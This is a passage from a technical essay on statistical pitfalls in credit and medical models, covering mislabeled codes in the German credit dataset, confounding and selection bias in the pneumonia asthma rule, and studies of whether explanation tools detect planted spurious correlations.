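Rules from other tools may need reinterpreting too. For one applicant, the Anchor and LORE rules compared earlier both required a "critical" credit history, and LORE's also required home ownership. If those labels come from the old table, the applicant was actually a tenant who had repaid earlier loans at the bank.

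Some copies of the file have changed the labels further. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) uses a version from the data science site Kaggle in which the account categories are "N/A", "Little", "Moderate" and "Rich". If these labels follow the old table, "Rich" borrowers had less than 200 marks, "Moderate" ones had nothing or were overdrawn, "Little" ones had no account, and the best-off customers are "N/A", so their high balances appear as missing values. An example prompt in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) describes a borrower with "an unknown amount in his checking account", which probably comes from the "N/A" category.

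The error also affects research on discrimination, because the old table appears to identify women. It labels 310 borrowers as divorced, separated or married women. The Hamburg table divides them into 106 such women and 204 single men, but the individual records don't show which borrowers are women. Penn State's table wrongly lists all 310 as single men. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* reports that many fairness studies have used sex from this file as a protected characteristic, some of them years after the correction.

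### When a wrong label changes the numbers

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes that the swapped labels for foreign workers don't affect numerical results, although they can make explanations look odd. The same is true of the account labels as long as a program treats the codes as unordered categories, but not if somebody uses the labels to order them.

The copy of *German* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, gives "no checking account" the value 0 and the other three categories the values 1 to 3, so the customers with the highest balances rank below everyone else. A straight line fitted to this scale predicts that each step up raises the share of bad loans by 9.5 percentage points, whereas on the original scale of 1 to 4 each step up lowers it by 12.8 points. The new scale also explains only 3.9% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 12.3% for the original. A decision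 tree could correct for this by splitting off the lowest value, but a linear model could not. A monotonicity constraint based on this order would force the model to be wrong.

Language models are another exception, because they read the labels. One test case in *FinTrust* (2025), a benchmark of how trustworthy these models are in finance, describes a customer with no checking account, either no earlier loans or all of them repaid, and a home of their own. The wording suggests that the labels come from the uncorrected file. If so, the customer actually rented, had a healthy account, and had a history of slow repayment. The case tests whether a model changes its answer when a sensitive detail changes. Qwen3 changed its answer after reasoning that being single might count slightly against the customer, but the corrected file has no category that contains only single men.

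Wrong labels could therefore make language models look worse at judging credit than they are. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) tested five language models in their default form. They correctly classified 47% to 66% of the German loans and 77% to 83% of the people in US census data on income. The accuracy of a conventional model trained on 50 examples was only 10 points lower on the loans (66% against 76%), while the language models' was 13 to 32 points lower. The two data sets differ in many ways, so this is only a hint. Running the same prompts with the corrected labels would test the effect of the wrong labels directly.

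Language models can also make a wrong label more convincing. *ReSS* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to explain, from its general knowledge, why a decision tree's conditions lead to the correct answer, then trains a second model on these explanations. With the old German labels, this method would explain why people without an account are good at repaying loans. Its hallucination test looks for inputs that don't exist, wrong values and false comparisons, so an explanation that faithfully repeated the wrong label would pass.

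### The surprise that remains

Correcting the table removed the surprises about accounts and credit history, but it created one about property. With the correct labels, owners of a house or land had bad loans more often than everyone else (43.5% against 27.5%). The difference is about four standard errors, so it would pass even the Bonferroni threshold for 80 single conditions. It also contradicts the loan officers' scoring, which gave four points for a house or land and one point for no known assets. Szepannek and Lübke dropped the property variable as implausible.

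There is a reasonable case for removing the variable. A bank has to defend its scoring model to customers and regulators, and it would struggle to justify refusing people because they own a house. The variable is also poorly defined, because "unknown" and "no assets" share a code. The safest group may therefore include wealthy people whose assets nobody recorded. The choice mattered little in this study, which used the data mainly to demonstrate a method for making scores fairer.

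But the evidence does not suggest another labelling error. The number of home owners now fits the number of property owners, and the separate housing variable shows the same pattern, with bad loans for 41% of home owners and 26% of tenants. The home owners and property owners are largely the same people, so this agreement adds little evidence about borrowers in general, but it does support the labels.

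The plausibility test also has a serious weakness. Under the old labels, owners of real estate appeared to have the fewest bad loans, so the variable would have passed the test with the wrong labels, and it failed only after they were corrected. Removing property was defensible as a choice about which model to use, but it did not correct an error in the data. It would be better to fit the model with and without the variable, report the difference in accuracy, and record the pattern as unexplained.

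### Correcting for the extra bad loans

The file is a stratified sample, so its compilers chose how many good and bad loans to include. Bad loans make up 30% of it, compared with around 5% in the original sources. The Hamburg description calls the data a stratified sample but also refers to the 1,000 borrowers as a population, so a reader could easily mistake 30% for the bank's real rate of bad loans.

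If the bad loans in the file are typical of the bank's bad loans, and likewise for the good ones, the correction is simple. Odds are the number of bad loans divided by the number of good ones, and the sampling multiplied them by the same factor in every group:

> corrected odds = odds in the file × (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.30 / 0.70) = odds in the file × 0.123

For the 394 borrowers covered by the rule, the odds in the file are 46/348, or 0.132. The corrected odds are 0.0162, so the share of bad loans falls from 11.7% to 1.6%. The same calculation gives the other rows:

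| Account with the bank (correct labels) | Bad loans in the file | Bad loans after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 10.7% |
| No balance, or overdrawn | 39.0% | 7.3% |
| 0 to under 200 marks | 22.2% | 3.4% |
| 200 marks or more, or salary account | 11.7% | 1.6% |

The correction leaves the order of the groups the same but changes the lending decision. With the file's costs, lending is profitable if more than 83.3% of borrowers are good. Only the last group is above that threshold in the file, but all four are after the correction, since even the group without an account has 89.3% good loans. A bank that relied on the file's uncorrected rates would turn away three profitable groups.

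Penn State's course makes this mistake when it calculates profits. It assumes that a good loan earns 35% and a bad one loses everything, so lending to all applicants loses 5.5% (0.70 × 35% − 0.30 × 100%), or 176 marks on an average loan of 3,200 marks. With 5% bad loans, the same policy earns 28.25%, or 904 marks per loan.

The accuracy of the corrected figures depends on the 5% estimate. If the bank's real rate was 3%, the rule's share of bad loans would be 0.9%, and if it was 10%, the share would be 3.3%. Reweighting also can't correct the labels. Applied to the old table, it would have made people "without an account" look almost free of risk.

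### A checklist for data errors

The German file has several kinds of error, and other popular data sets have more. The two discussed below, both from *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, are Adult, which contains US census records on income, and COMPAS, which contains data on criminal defendants.

| Check | Telltale sign | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code table | Several inputs contradict expectations, or two columns contradict each other | Match the counts with an independent source | German credit: over 700 home owners but 282 owners of real estate |
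| Units | A supposed quantity has only a few whole-number values | Replace the codes with the ranges they stand for | *FinTrust*: "installment rate 4%", where code 4 means less than 20% of income |
| Missing-value and special codes | An "unknown" group has unusual outcomes, or many values equal a number such as 99,999 | Separate "unknown" from "none", and mark capped values | Adult: capital gains stop at $99,999 to protect identities |
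| Label rules | Documents define the outcome differently, or similar cases have different labels | Find out who assigned the labels and from what records | COMPAS: the outcome is a new arrest, not a new offence |
| Duplicates and wrong matches | Rows repeat, or one person has conflicting records | Remove repeats before dividing the data, and check the matching | COMPAS: records joined by name and date of birth, with some mismatches |
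| Information from after the outcome | An input predicts almost perfectly, or accuracy collapses on new cases | Rebuild each record as it stood at the time of the decision | COMPAS: rates of reoffending depend falsely on time, which leaks the outcome |

The code table comes first because the other checks are hard to interpret without it. Units come next, because mistaking a code for a measurement can hide an unexpected association. In the German file, instalment code 1 means instalments of at least 35% of income, and code 4 means less than 20%. The share of bad loans rises from 25.0% at code 1 to 33.4% at code 4, so the borrowers with the lightest burden had the highest share of bad loans. The difference is modest, but it is unexpected because larger instalments should be harder to pay. Anyone who reads the codes as percentages of income will miss this, because bad loans will seem to rise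 with the size of the instalment.

For label rules, an analyst should check what the outcome column records. Penn State and Raco both describe it as the bank's opinion of the customer, but the corrected data set defines a good loan as one where the borrower complied with the contract. The difference matters because a rule that predicts the bank's opinion may reveal the bank's prejudices, while one that predicts repayment describes what borrowers did. If the labels come from a person's judgement, as in the credit card data that a bank manager relabelled with RuleExplorer, the analyst needs a second person to judge the disputed cases independently.

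Duplicates do the most harm when copies of a case are in both the training and the test data, because the model is then tested on cases it has already seen and can look more accurate than it is. In the German file, 367 borrowers had taken more than one loan from the bank, counting the current one. Some of them could appear twice, but the file has no customer numbers, so an analyst can search only for identical rows.

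The last check remains unresolved for the account rule, even with the correct label, because neither the Hamburg table nor the corrected data set shows when the bank recorded each balance. The balance is a fair predictor if the bank recorded it when the customer applied. But if the bank recorded it after some borrowers had missed payments, an overdrawn account might be a result of the bad loan and would be useless for judging a new applicant. Few people are likely to ask when the balances were recorded, because the corrected rule looks so reasonable.

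## How to tell a real relationship from confounding or selection

An association can lead to a dangerous decision even when it comes from accurate, correctly labeled records. The best-known example is from a US project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One of its models contained a rule that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for people with pneumonia.

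### The asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models, including a neural network and a set of if-then rules. The data were the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died there. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how the rule learner worked. One program generated a large number of plausible rules, and a second selected a subset of them. The second program usually applied a heavier penalty for labeling a patient who died as low-risk than for the opposite mistake. The paper's two example rules are unsurprising; one predicts high risk for patients with very low blood pressure.

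*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), a later account of the asthma rule, reports that the rule reflected a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would deny asthmatics the care that had kept them alive.

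The neural network was the most accurate model. On one data set its AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.) The team still judged the network too risky for real patients and used logistic regression, because they worried about what else the network might have learned besides the asthma pattern. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, for example, the network might have learned to send them home, and nobody would have known. The asthma pattern alone was not enough to rule out the network. The logistic regression had learned it too, and although the team could correct that by changing one weight, there were also ways to repair the network.

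This worry was justified, because the rules had exposed only one of several dangerous patterns. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalised additive model on the same patients. Such a model adds up a separate risk curve for each input, so a reader can inspect every curve. It found the asthma pattern again and also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease to the list and notes that the rule learner had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease.

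### Evidence for the treatment explanation

There is little direct evidence for the well-known explanation of the rule. According to Caruana, the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They suggested that asthmatics probably noticed breathing problems early and sought help sooner, and that they probably went straight into hospital, or possibly even into intensive care. The doctors offered these reasons after seeing the rule, and the models could not be used to test them because none of the 46 inputs recorded patients' treatment.

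Selection could also produce the pattern, since the data covered only people in hospital. In an invented example, 1,000 asthmatics and 1,000 other people have pneumonia, and 200 in each group are severely ill. With or without asthma, 20% of the severe cases and 1% of the mild ones die. The hospital admits every asthmatic as a precaution, but only 400 of the others, made up of all 200 severe cases and 200 mild ones. Among those admitted, 4.8% of the asthmatics die, compared with 10.5% of the others, so asthma looks protective even though it doesn't change anyone's chance of dying.

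Studies of influenza patients allow a partial test. *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, 2013) examined 1,520 patients in 75 UK hospitals during the 2009 pandemic. Of the asthmatics, 11.2% needed intensive care or died, compared with 19.8% of the other patients. If selection were the reason, the asthmatics should have been less ill on arrival. But according to a summary of the study in *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection*, they had pneumonia as often as the others and were more likely to have severe breathing problems.

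The evidence on treatment is mixed. The same summary reports that taking steroids before admission accounted for part of the asthmatics' advantage, although steroids helped only patients with asthma. *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection* reports that in US hospitals, 61% of asthmatics received steroids, compared with 29% of other patients, but asthmatics were no more likely to receive antiviral drugs (74% compared with 80%). *Asthma in older people hospitalized with influenza in Spain* provides evidence against the idea that asthmatics seek help sooner, since asthmatics there had had symptoms for longer before admission but still died less often. The UK figures also fit poorly with the idea that asthmatics go straight to intensive care, because the outcome that was rarer among them included needing intensive care.

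These patients had a different illness and fell ill about twenty years later, so the treatment explanation for the original data remains plausible but untested. The decision about the model did not depend on that explanation, because whether the cause was better treatment or easier admission, the rule understated how risky staying home would be for asthmatics compared with other patients.

### Three causal structures

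Analysts often try to remove a misleading association by adjusting for a third variable, which means comparing only cases with the same value of that variable. Whether this helps depends on how the third variable, *C*, is connected to the input, *X*, and the outcome, *Y*. Szepannek and Lübke distinguish three basic structures.

A common cause of two variables is a confounder (*X* ← *C* → *Y*), and adjusting for it removes the false link it creates between them. In the earlier email example, the common cause was age. Overall, 88.5% of borrowers without an email address had good loans, compared with 32% of those with one. But with or without an email address, the share was 90% among borrowers aged 60 or over and 30% among younger borrowers.

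An intermediate step, *C*, lies on the path from input to outcome, *X* → *C* → *Y*, so adjusting for it can hide a real effect. Suppose losing a job leads people to overdraw their accounts, and the overdraft leads to default. An analyst who compares only people with equal overdrafts will find that losing a job hardly matters.

A common effect *C* depends on both *X* and *Y* (*X* → *C* ← *Y*), and adjusting for it creates a link between them that did not exist before. The same happens if *C* depends on *X* and on some cause of *Y*. In the invented hospital, admission depends on asthma and on how ill the patient is, so asthma looks protective in a comparison among inpatients. This adjustment is built into any file that contains only admitted patients, even if the analyst did not choose it.

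One variable can play two of these roles. If the treatment explanation is right, intensive care is an intermediate step between asthma and survival. It is also a common effect of asthma and severity, because doctors send people there when they are very ill. If an analyst tried to find the true danger of asthma by comparing only intensive care patients, asthma could still look protective, because asthmatics admitted as a precaution would be compared with others admitted because they were close to death. To adjust correctly, the analyst would also need a good measure of severity.

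An analyst can rarely tell from the data alone which structure is right. A table of counts for three variables can fit all of them, so the analyst has to know from other sources which variable came first and who decided what.

### Selection in lending

Refused applicants have no repayment record, so any association in a bank's repayment records holds among accepted applicants, and acceptance is a common effect of many inputs. Sometimes nobody outside the bank knows how it chose them. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* notes that an earlier screening had selected the people in the FICO data as being at risk of default, and that the screening rule did not come with the data. About half of them defaulted.

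In this constructed example, selection reverses an association. A bank has 10,000 borrowers, some of whom have a guarantor, who promises to repay if the borrower does not.

| Invented borrowers | Number | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account, guarantor | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| No account, no guarantor | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| **No account, all** | **1,000** | **56** | **5.6%** |
| Account, guarantor | 900 | 18 | 2% |
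| Account, no guarantor | 8,100 | 810 | 10% |
| **Account, all** | **9,000** | **828** | **9.2%** |

A rule learner without access to the guarantor column would correctly find that borrowers without an account default less often overall. But among borrowers with a guarantor, those without an account default twice as often as account holders, and the same is true among borrowers without a guarantor. The overall comparison is reversed because 90% of borrowers without an account have a guarantor, compared with 10% of account holders. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

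To compare the two groups fairly, the analyst can give both the same mix of guarantors:

> Pr(default | *do*(*x*)) = Σ Pr(default | *x*, *c*) × Pr(*c*)

Here *x* is account status and *c* is whether the borrower has a guarantor. In the whole file, 18% of borrowers have a guarantor. The adjusted default rate is 0.18 × 4% + 0.82 × 20% = 17.1% without an account and 0.18 × 2% + 0.82 × 10% = 8.6% with one. The calculation gives the causal quantity on the left-hand side of the formula only if nothing else distorts the comparison.

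The imbalance came from the bank's refusals. Suppose 9,000 people without an account applied, and 10% of them had a guarantor, the same share as among account holders. The bank accepted all 900 who had a guarantor but only 100 of the 8,100 who didn't. If the 8,000 it refused would have defaulted at the same rate as the 100 it accepted without a guarantor, the default rate for all 9,000 applicants would have been 18.4%, exactly twice the rate for account holders.

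Lenders call this kind of estimate reject inference. Its weakness is that the 8,000 may have been worse risks than the 100 people the bank accepted, since the bank presumably had some reason to accept those 100, such as a high income. If 40% of the 8,000 would have defaulted, the rate for all 9,000 would be 36.2%. The bank can't tell from its records which figure is closer to the truth.

The same table could also arise if the bank told everyone without an account to find a guarantor and most of them did. The guarantor is then an intermediate step, and 5.6% is a good forecast for future borrowers without an account as long as the bank keeps its requirement. It is a bad forecast if the bank reads the rule, decides these people are safe, and stops asking for guarantors. On the next 1,000 loans to people with neither an account nor a guarantor, the bank would expect 56 defaults and get about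 200.

### Tests an analyst can run

**Comparison within groups** is the easiest test because it needs only the existing file. In the example it shows the reversal, although the groups can become small. The 20% rate is based on 100 people and has a 95% interval of about 12% to 28%. The difference from account holders without a guarantor is still 3.3 standard errors, and the difference between the two groups with guarantors is 2.5 standard errors. The test can show that a recorded variable accounts for an association, but it can't rule out unrecorded variables, and it gives misleading results if the analyst adjusts for a common effect.

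**Data from another period or lender.** If an association disappears in new data, it was probably a coincidence or depended on local conditions, and the analyst should not rely on it. If it reappears, it is at least stable, but it can still be misleading, because a second bank that also demands guarantors will have the same pattern. Asthmatics did better in influenza data from both the UK and Spain, and the repetition did not establish why. The most useful comparison is with a lender that does not follow the practice suspected of causing the pattern, in this case one that never asks for guarantors.

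**A past policy change.** Suppose the invented bank once dropped its guarantor requirement, and the default rate among new borrowers without an account rose from 5.6% to 18.4%. Meanwhile, the rate among account holders, whom the change did not affect, rose from 9.2% to 10.2%. The economy may explain that 1-point rise. Subtracting it from the 12.8-point rise among borrowers without an account leaves 11.8 points for the policy change. This calculation assumes that the two groups' default rates would otherwise have risen by the same amount. It also assumes that the same sort of people kept applying, but dropping the requirement may have attracted riskier customers. The analyst can check for changes in applicants' incomes and ages, but not in their intentions.

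**Trial acceptance.** The bank can lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it lends to 200 applicants who have neither an account nor a guarantor, and 40 default, the estimated default rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 26%, and no reject inference is needed. In the German credit data, a bad loan loses five times what a good one earns, so the 40 bad loans would lose the profit on 200 good loans and the other 160 would earn most of it back, for a net cost of the profit on 40 good loans. If 40% default, the net cost is the profit on 280. Borrowers who default also suffer, so a bank might start with small loans, but the result then applies only to small loans. The sample has to be random, because if loan officers pick the most promising applicants, selection will bias the estimate again. The trial shows how often these applicants default, but not whether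 lacking an account is the reason.

Experiments are more constrained in medicine. Cooper and colleagues concluded that an ideal pneumonia database would require sending patients home or to hospital at random, which would be unethical because some severely ill people would go home. They suggested randomising clinicians instead, so that half could see the model's predictions and half could not. The model would be useful if the first group's patients did at least as well as the second group's and more of them stayed at home. Such a trial would test the decision directly, even if the effect of asthma remained unknown.

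**Expert interviews.** Experts know things the data leave out, such as who needs a guarantor or which patients go straight to intensive care. It is best to ask them about procedure before showing them the rule. For example, an analyst might ask a loan officer what happens to applicants without an account. If the officer answers, "We want a guarantor," the analyst knows to look for a guarantor variable. Interviews can't show how large the effect is, and staff may not follow official procedure. Analysts can check both against applications and loan files.

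### Why a plausible story is weak evidence

People can usually explain a pattern once they have seen it, so a convincing explanation is only weak evidence that the pattern is real. Suppose experts can find a convincing explanation for 90% of real relationships and 80% of false ones. If a relationship has a 50% chance of being real, finding a convincing explanation raises that probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%.

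The pneumonia model's risk curve for age has a small jump at 67 and another at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first occurs because retirement changes people's activity and health insurance, and the second because doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers note that the second jump may be an artefact of the model, and they propose training it on other samples to see whether the jump persists. They also warn that the curves in general may reflect overfitting, correlated inputs or unmeasured variables.

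A story becomes better evidence if it predicts something that nobody has looked at yet. If extra treatment protects asthmatics, hospital records should show that they received more of it, and their advantage should shrink or reverse among patients treated at home. If easier admission is the reason, asthmatics should be less ill when they arrive. Data can therefore favour one story over the other, as they did in the influenza studies. Similarly, if people with no account are good credit risks because they bank elsewhere, they should have good credit records at other banks. An analyst who cannot think of any result that would count against a story should give it no weight.

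### Will it hold, and is it safe to act on?

The question "Is this association real?" covers both whether the association will still hold when the model is in use and whether it is safe and fair to act on it. The two answers can differ, and they depend on the decision being made.

Caruana compares two uses of the asthma pattern. An insurance company should use it to predict how many patients will survive and how much their care will cost, because asthmatics with pneumonia do die less often under current treatment. A hospital should not use it to decide whom to admit. The prediction is equally accurate in both cases when the model is first deployed, but the insurer's forecast doesn't affect treatment, whereas the hospital's decisions would change the treatment that made the prediction true.

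Other rules fail on the first question. The "industry = Bank" rule for share prices held only while bank shares were rising, so it was useless afterwards. Neither question has an answer yet for property ownership in the corrected German data.

An association can also hold, pose no danger, and still be unfair. If people without an account or a guarantor default 20% of the time, a bank can refuse them all and be right on average. But some of them may lack an account because other banks turned them away, so refusing them repeats those banks' decisions. Leaving out a protected characteristic such as sex does not solve this problem, just as dropping age did not in the email example. Szepannek and Lübke tested a correction on the German data. They invented a gender variable, linked it to account status, and replaced each input with the part that gender could not predict. The correction reduced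 accuracy only slightly unless gender and the inputs were strongly correlated. When the correlation is strong, a lender has to decide how much accuracy to give up, since testing the data cannot determine the right amount.

### Keep, constrain, remove or collect

If an association holds in new data and the decision will not undermine it, the analyst should keep it and recheck it periodically. If a recorded variable distorts the association, keeping both variables is usually better than dropping one. The table shows what different models would predict for the invented bank's borrowers without a guarantor, assuming each model fits its inputs perfectly.

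| Inputs in the model | No account (actual rate 20%) | Account (actual rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Account only | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| Account only, with a direction constraint | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Guarantor only | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Account and guarantor | 20% | 10% |

Requiring that the lack of an account never lower the predicted risk removes the absurd result but doesn't recover the correct one. The best fit under this constraint predicts the average risk for everyone. When the guarantor column is present, the constraint changes nothing, because the fitted rates already satisfy it. Constraints are therefore useful when the direction of the relationship is known from another source and the missing variable is unavailable.

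The constraints usually reduce accuracy only slightly. On the FICO data, a simple scoring model with constraints classified 73.6% of cases correctly, compared with 73.1% for ordinary logistic regression on the same ranges, a difference well within the variation between test samples. In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso report a slight loss on LendingClub loans, visible only in the second decimal place. More importantly, they found that the constrained model pulled scores towards the average. Some low-risk borrowers, often younger people with higher incomes, therefore received a higher predicted risk, while some people who went on to default received a lower one. An analyst who looks only at overall accuracy will miss these changes.

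Removing an input is right when the association is a coincidence or an error, and it can improve a model, as removing the industry input did for bank shares. In the table, however, removing account status hides half the risk of borrowers with neither an account nor a guarantor, and removing the guarantor column instead would bring back the reversal.

Removing variables may also fail to remove the pattern. Caruana warns that dropping asthma, chest pain and heart disease from the pneumonia data does not solve the problem. The data also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which a retrained model could use to identify many of the same patients. He advises keeping such variables and editing the model after training. In an additive model, this means setting the effect of asthma to zero or changing it to a positive risk. Setting it to zero treats asthmatics like everyone else, which probably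 still understates their risk at home. The pneumonia data can't show what the positive value should be, so it has to come from experts or other data.

Removing an input can make a model less accurate even if that input has no influence on the outcome. Khani and Liang (2021) prove this for certain linear models in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. It happens when there are too few training cases to determine all the weights, so many models fit equally well and the training method determines which one results. Suppose the outcome is 2*a* + 2*b*, and a third input, *s*, has no influence on it but always equals *a* + 2*b*. The only training case has *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *s* = 1, so its outcome is 2. A method that selects the smallest weights (by the sum of their squares) will give *a* and *s* a weight of 1 each. Its prediction, *a* + *s*, equals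 2*a* + 2*b*, which is correct for every case. Without *s*, the method gives *a* a weight of 2 and ignores *b*.

The benefit lasts only while *s* keeps its relationship to *a* and *b*. In a population where that relationship does not hold, the model with *s* may perform worse than the model without it. An analyst should compare the two models on data from the setting where the bank or hospital will use them, and report the results for each group as well as overall.

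The pneumonia team responded by choosing a model that people can inspect, and on the 14,199 patients this sacrificed little predictive performance. The neural network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's, and Cooper and colleagues found that the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. On the other data set the gap in AUC was 0.09, so choosing the inspectable model there would mean a much larger loss.

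**Collecting data.** When the existing records can't answer the question, one can collect better ones or leave the decision to people. The pneumonia researchers later used data on 2,287 patients, including people treated at home. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) also expanded the definition of a bad result from death alone to include severe complications and admission to intensive care for problems such as respiratory failure. An asthmatic whom intensive care saved from respiratory failure therefore no longer counted as a success. The new rule learner produced 35 rules using 22 variables, none of them named for asthma, but with only 1,601 patients to learn from, it may have had too few asthmatics to find a pattern. Enrolment took more than two years at five medical institutions, and 43% of eligible patients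 did not take part, which could also introduce selection.

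## How often explanation tools detect planted associations

The pneumonia rules exposed the asthma pattern but missed others like it. With real data, nobody has a complete list of the false associations a model has learned, so nobody can say what share of them a tool finds. Researchers therefore plant an association themselves. They add a false signal to the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and test whether an explanation reveals it.

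### Confirming that the model uses the signal

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, set out a design that later studies have borrowed and criticised. In one task, a model sorted X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. They pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the training images of one group, children just before puberty, so that the model could recognise this group from the tag alone.

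A model trained on these images might still ignore the tag. To find out, the researchers take images without the tag that the model does not place in the tagged group, *j*, add the tag, and run the model again. The spurious score is the share that the model now places in *j*:

> spurious score = Pr(model predicts *j* with the signal | it did not predict *j* without the signal)

A model counts as reliant if its score is above 0.85. It counts as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every signal and every group.

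This is the earlier check of changing only one input, applied to images. For the invented bank whose model used only age, a missing email address would score 0 and being 60 or over would score 1.

The normal models matter as much as the reliant ones, because a tool that flagged every model would detect every planted signal.

### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues compare explanations in three ways:

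| Measure | Explanations compared | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | A reliant model's explanation of an image with the signal, and an ideal one that highlights only the signal | Similar |
| Cause for concern | Reliant and normal models' explanations of an image without the signal | Different |
| False alarm | Reliant and normal models' explanations of an image with the signal | Different |

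The cause-for-concern measure represents an auditor who has never heard of the tag and so has no reason to pick out images that contain it. If the two models' explanations of ordinary images look alike, nothing will alert this auditor. The false-alarm measure checks whether explanations of a normal model also highlight the tag. If they do, a highlighted tag is poor evidence that a model uses it. A variant of this measure compares the normal model's explanation with the ideal explanation, which highlights only the tag.

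For feature attributions, which on images take the form of heatmaps, the paper measures similarity with an index of how alike two pictures look. It treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the averages for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
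| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the tag-only ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Guided Backprop is the best method at detecting a known tag and the worst on everything else. Its heatmaps look much the same for different models. On photographs of dogs, the plain gradient method did even worse. Its heatmaps were closer to the tag-only ideal for normal models (0.76) than for models that relied on the tag (0.71), so a highlighted tag was not evidence that a model relied on it.

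The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret because they lack a baseline. The paper concludes that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag, but scores of 0.35 to 0.39 are weak similarity by its own rule of thumb, which should count in the methods' favour. However, if the heatmaps of two normal models with different random seeds also had a similarity of 0.37, an auditor could learn nothing from such a score.

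The paper also tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". Training-example ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The results for the three planted signals were:

| Method | Tag, known | Stripes, known | Background blur, known | Any signal, unknown |
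|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | Detected | Detected | Unreliable | Not reliably detected |
| Concept activation | Detected | Detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Training-example ranking | Detected | Detected | Detected | Not detected |

Concept activation also gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps. But the user has to think of the concept first, and testing only parts of the hand did not distinguish models that relied on the planted association from normal ones. Training-example ranking also depends on luck, because the auditor has to choose a tagged image and then notice that the top-ranked training images have tags too. None of these results is a detection rate. The next section covers the paper's test with 200 people.

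### Information that a person cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the measures themselves were faulty. They made artificial heatmaps for a simple task, some ideal and some pure noise. The ideal heatmaps and the noise scored 1.000 and 0.965 respectively for known-signal detection, 0.991 and 0.996 for cause for concern, and 0.990 and 0.996 for false alarms, so the measures barely distinguished a perfect tool from a useless one.

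Their alternative is to train a classifier that sees one explanation at a time and guesses whether the model behind it is reliant or normal. For each planted signal, they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal models. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and the researchers then tested it on the other 30. In theory, the classifier's average loss, measured in bits, is

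> loss = 1 − *D* + *E*

where *D* measures how far apart the two sets of explanations are (0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap) and *E* is the classifier's own imperfection. In practice *E* was too large to ignore, so the score they report is the classifier's accuracy, with 50% as the chance level. The noise heatmaps got 51% and the ideal ones 82%.

The real tools did better than chance on both image sets, which contain simple computer-drawn shapes. The ranges cover three signals: a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image.

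| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
| Training-example ranking | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Concept extraction | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

The most surprising result came from images without the signal, in classes that never had it. An ideal heatmap for these images would be the same for both kinds of model, and as expected, the classifier's accuracy on ideal heatmaps was 49%. Its accuracy on real heatmaps from 3dshapes was 98% to 100%, even though a person would see nothing odd in them.

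A classifier can do this because it is trained on 140 labelled models and can add up small differences over every pixel. Suppose the attribution for one patch of the image averages 0.112 in reliant models and 0.108 in normal ones. A classifier trained on thousands of examples can use that difference, but an auditor with one model and one heatmap has no other heatmaps to compare it with.

The classifier's accuracy is a poor forecast of its performance in an audit, for two reasons. It was trained on models with the same planted signal it later had to detect, so the signal was unknown only in that nobody described it. It also saw equal numbers of reliant and normal models. If only ten models in 100 were reliant and the classifier was right about 80% of each kind, it would flag eight reliant models and 18 normal ones. Even a correct flag would not identify the false association, while an if-then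 rule would at least show its conditions.

### False alarms in tabular data

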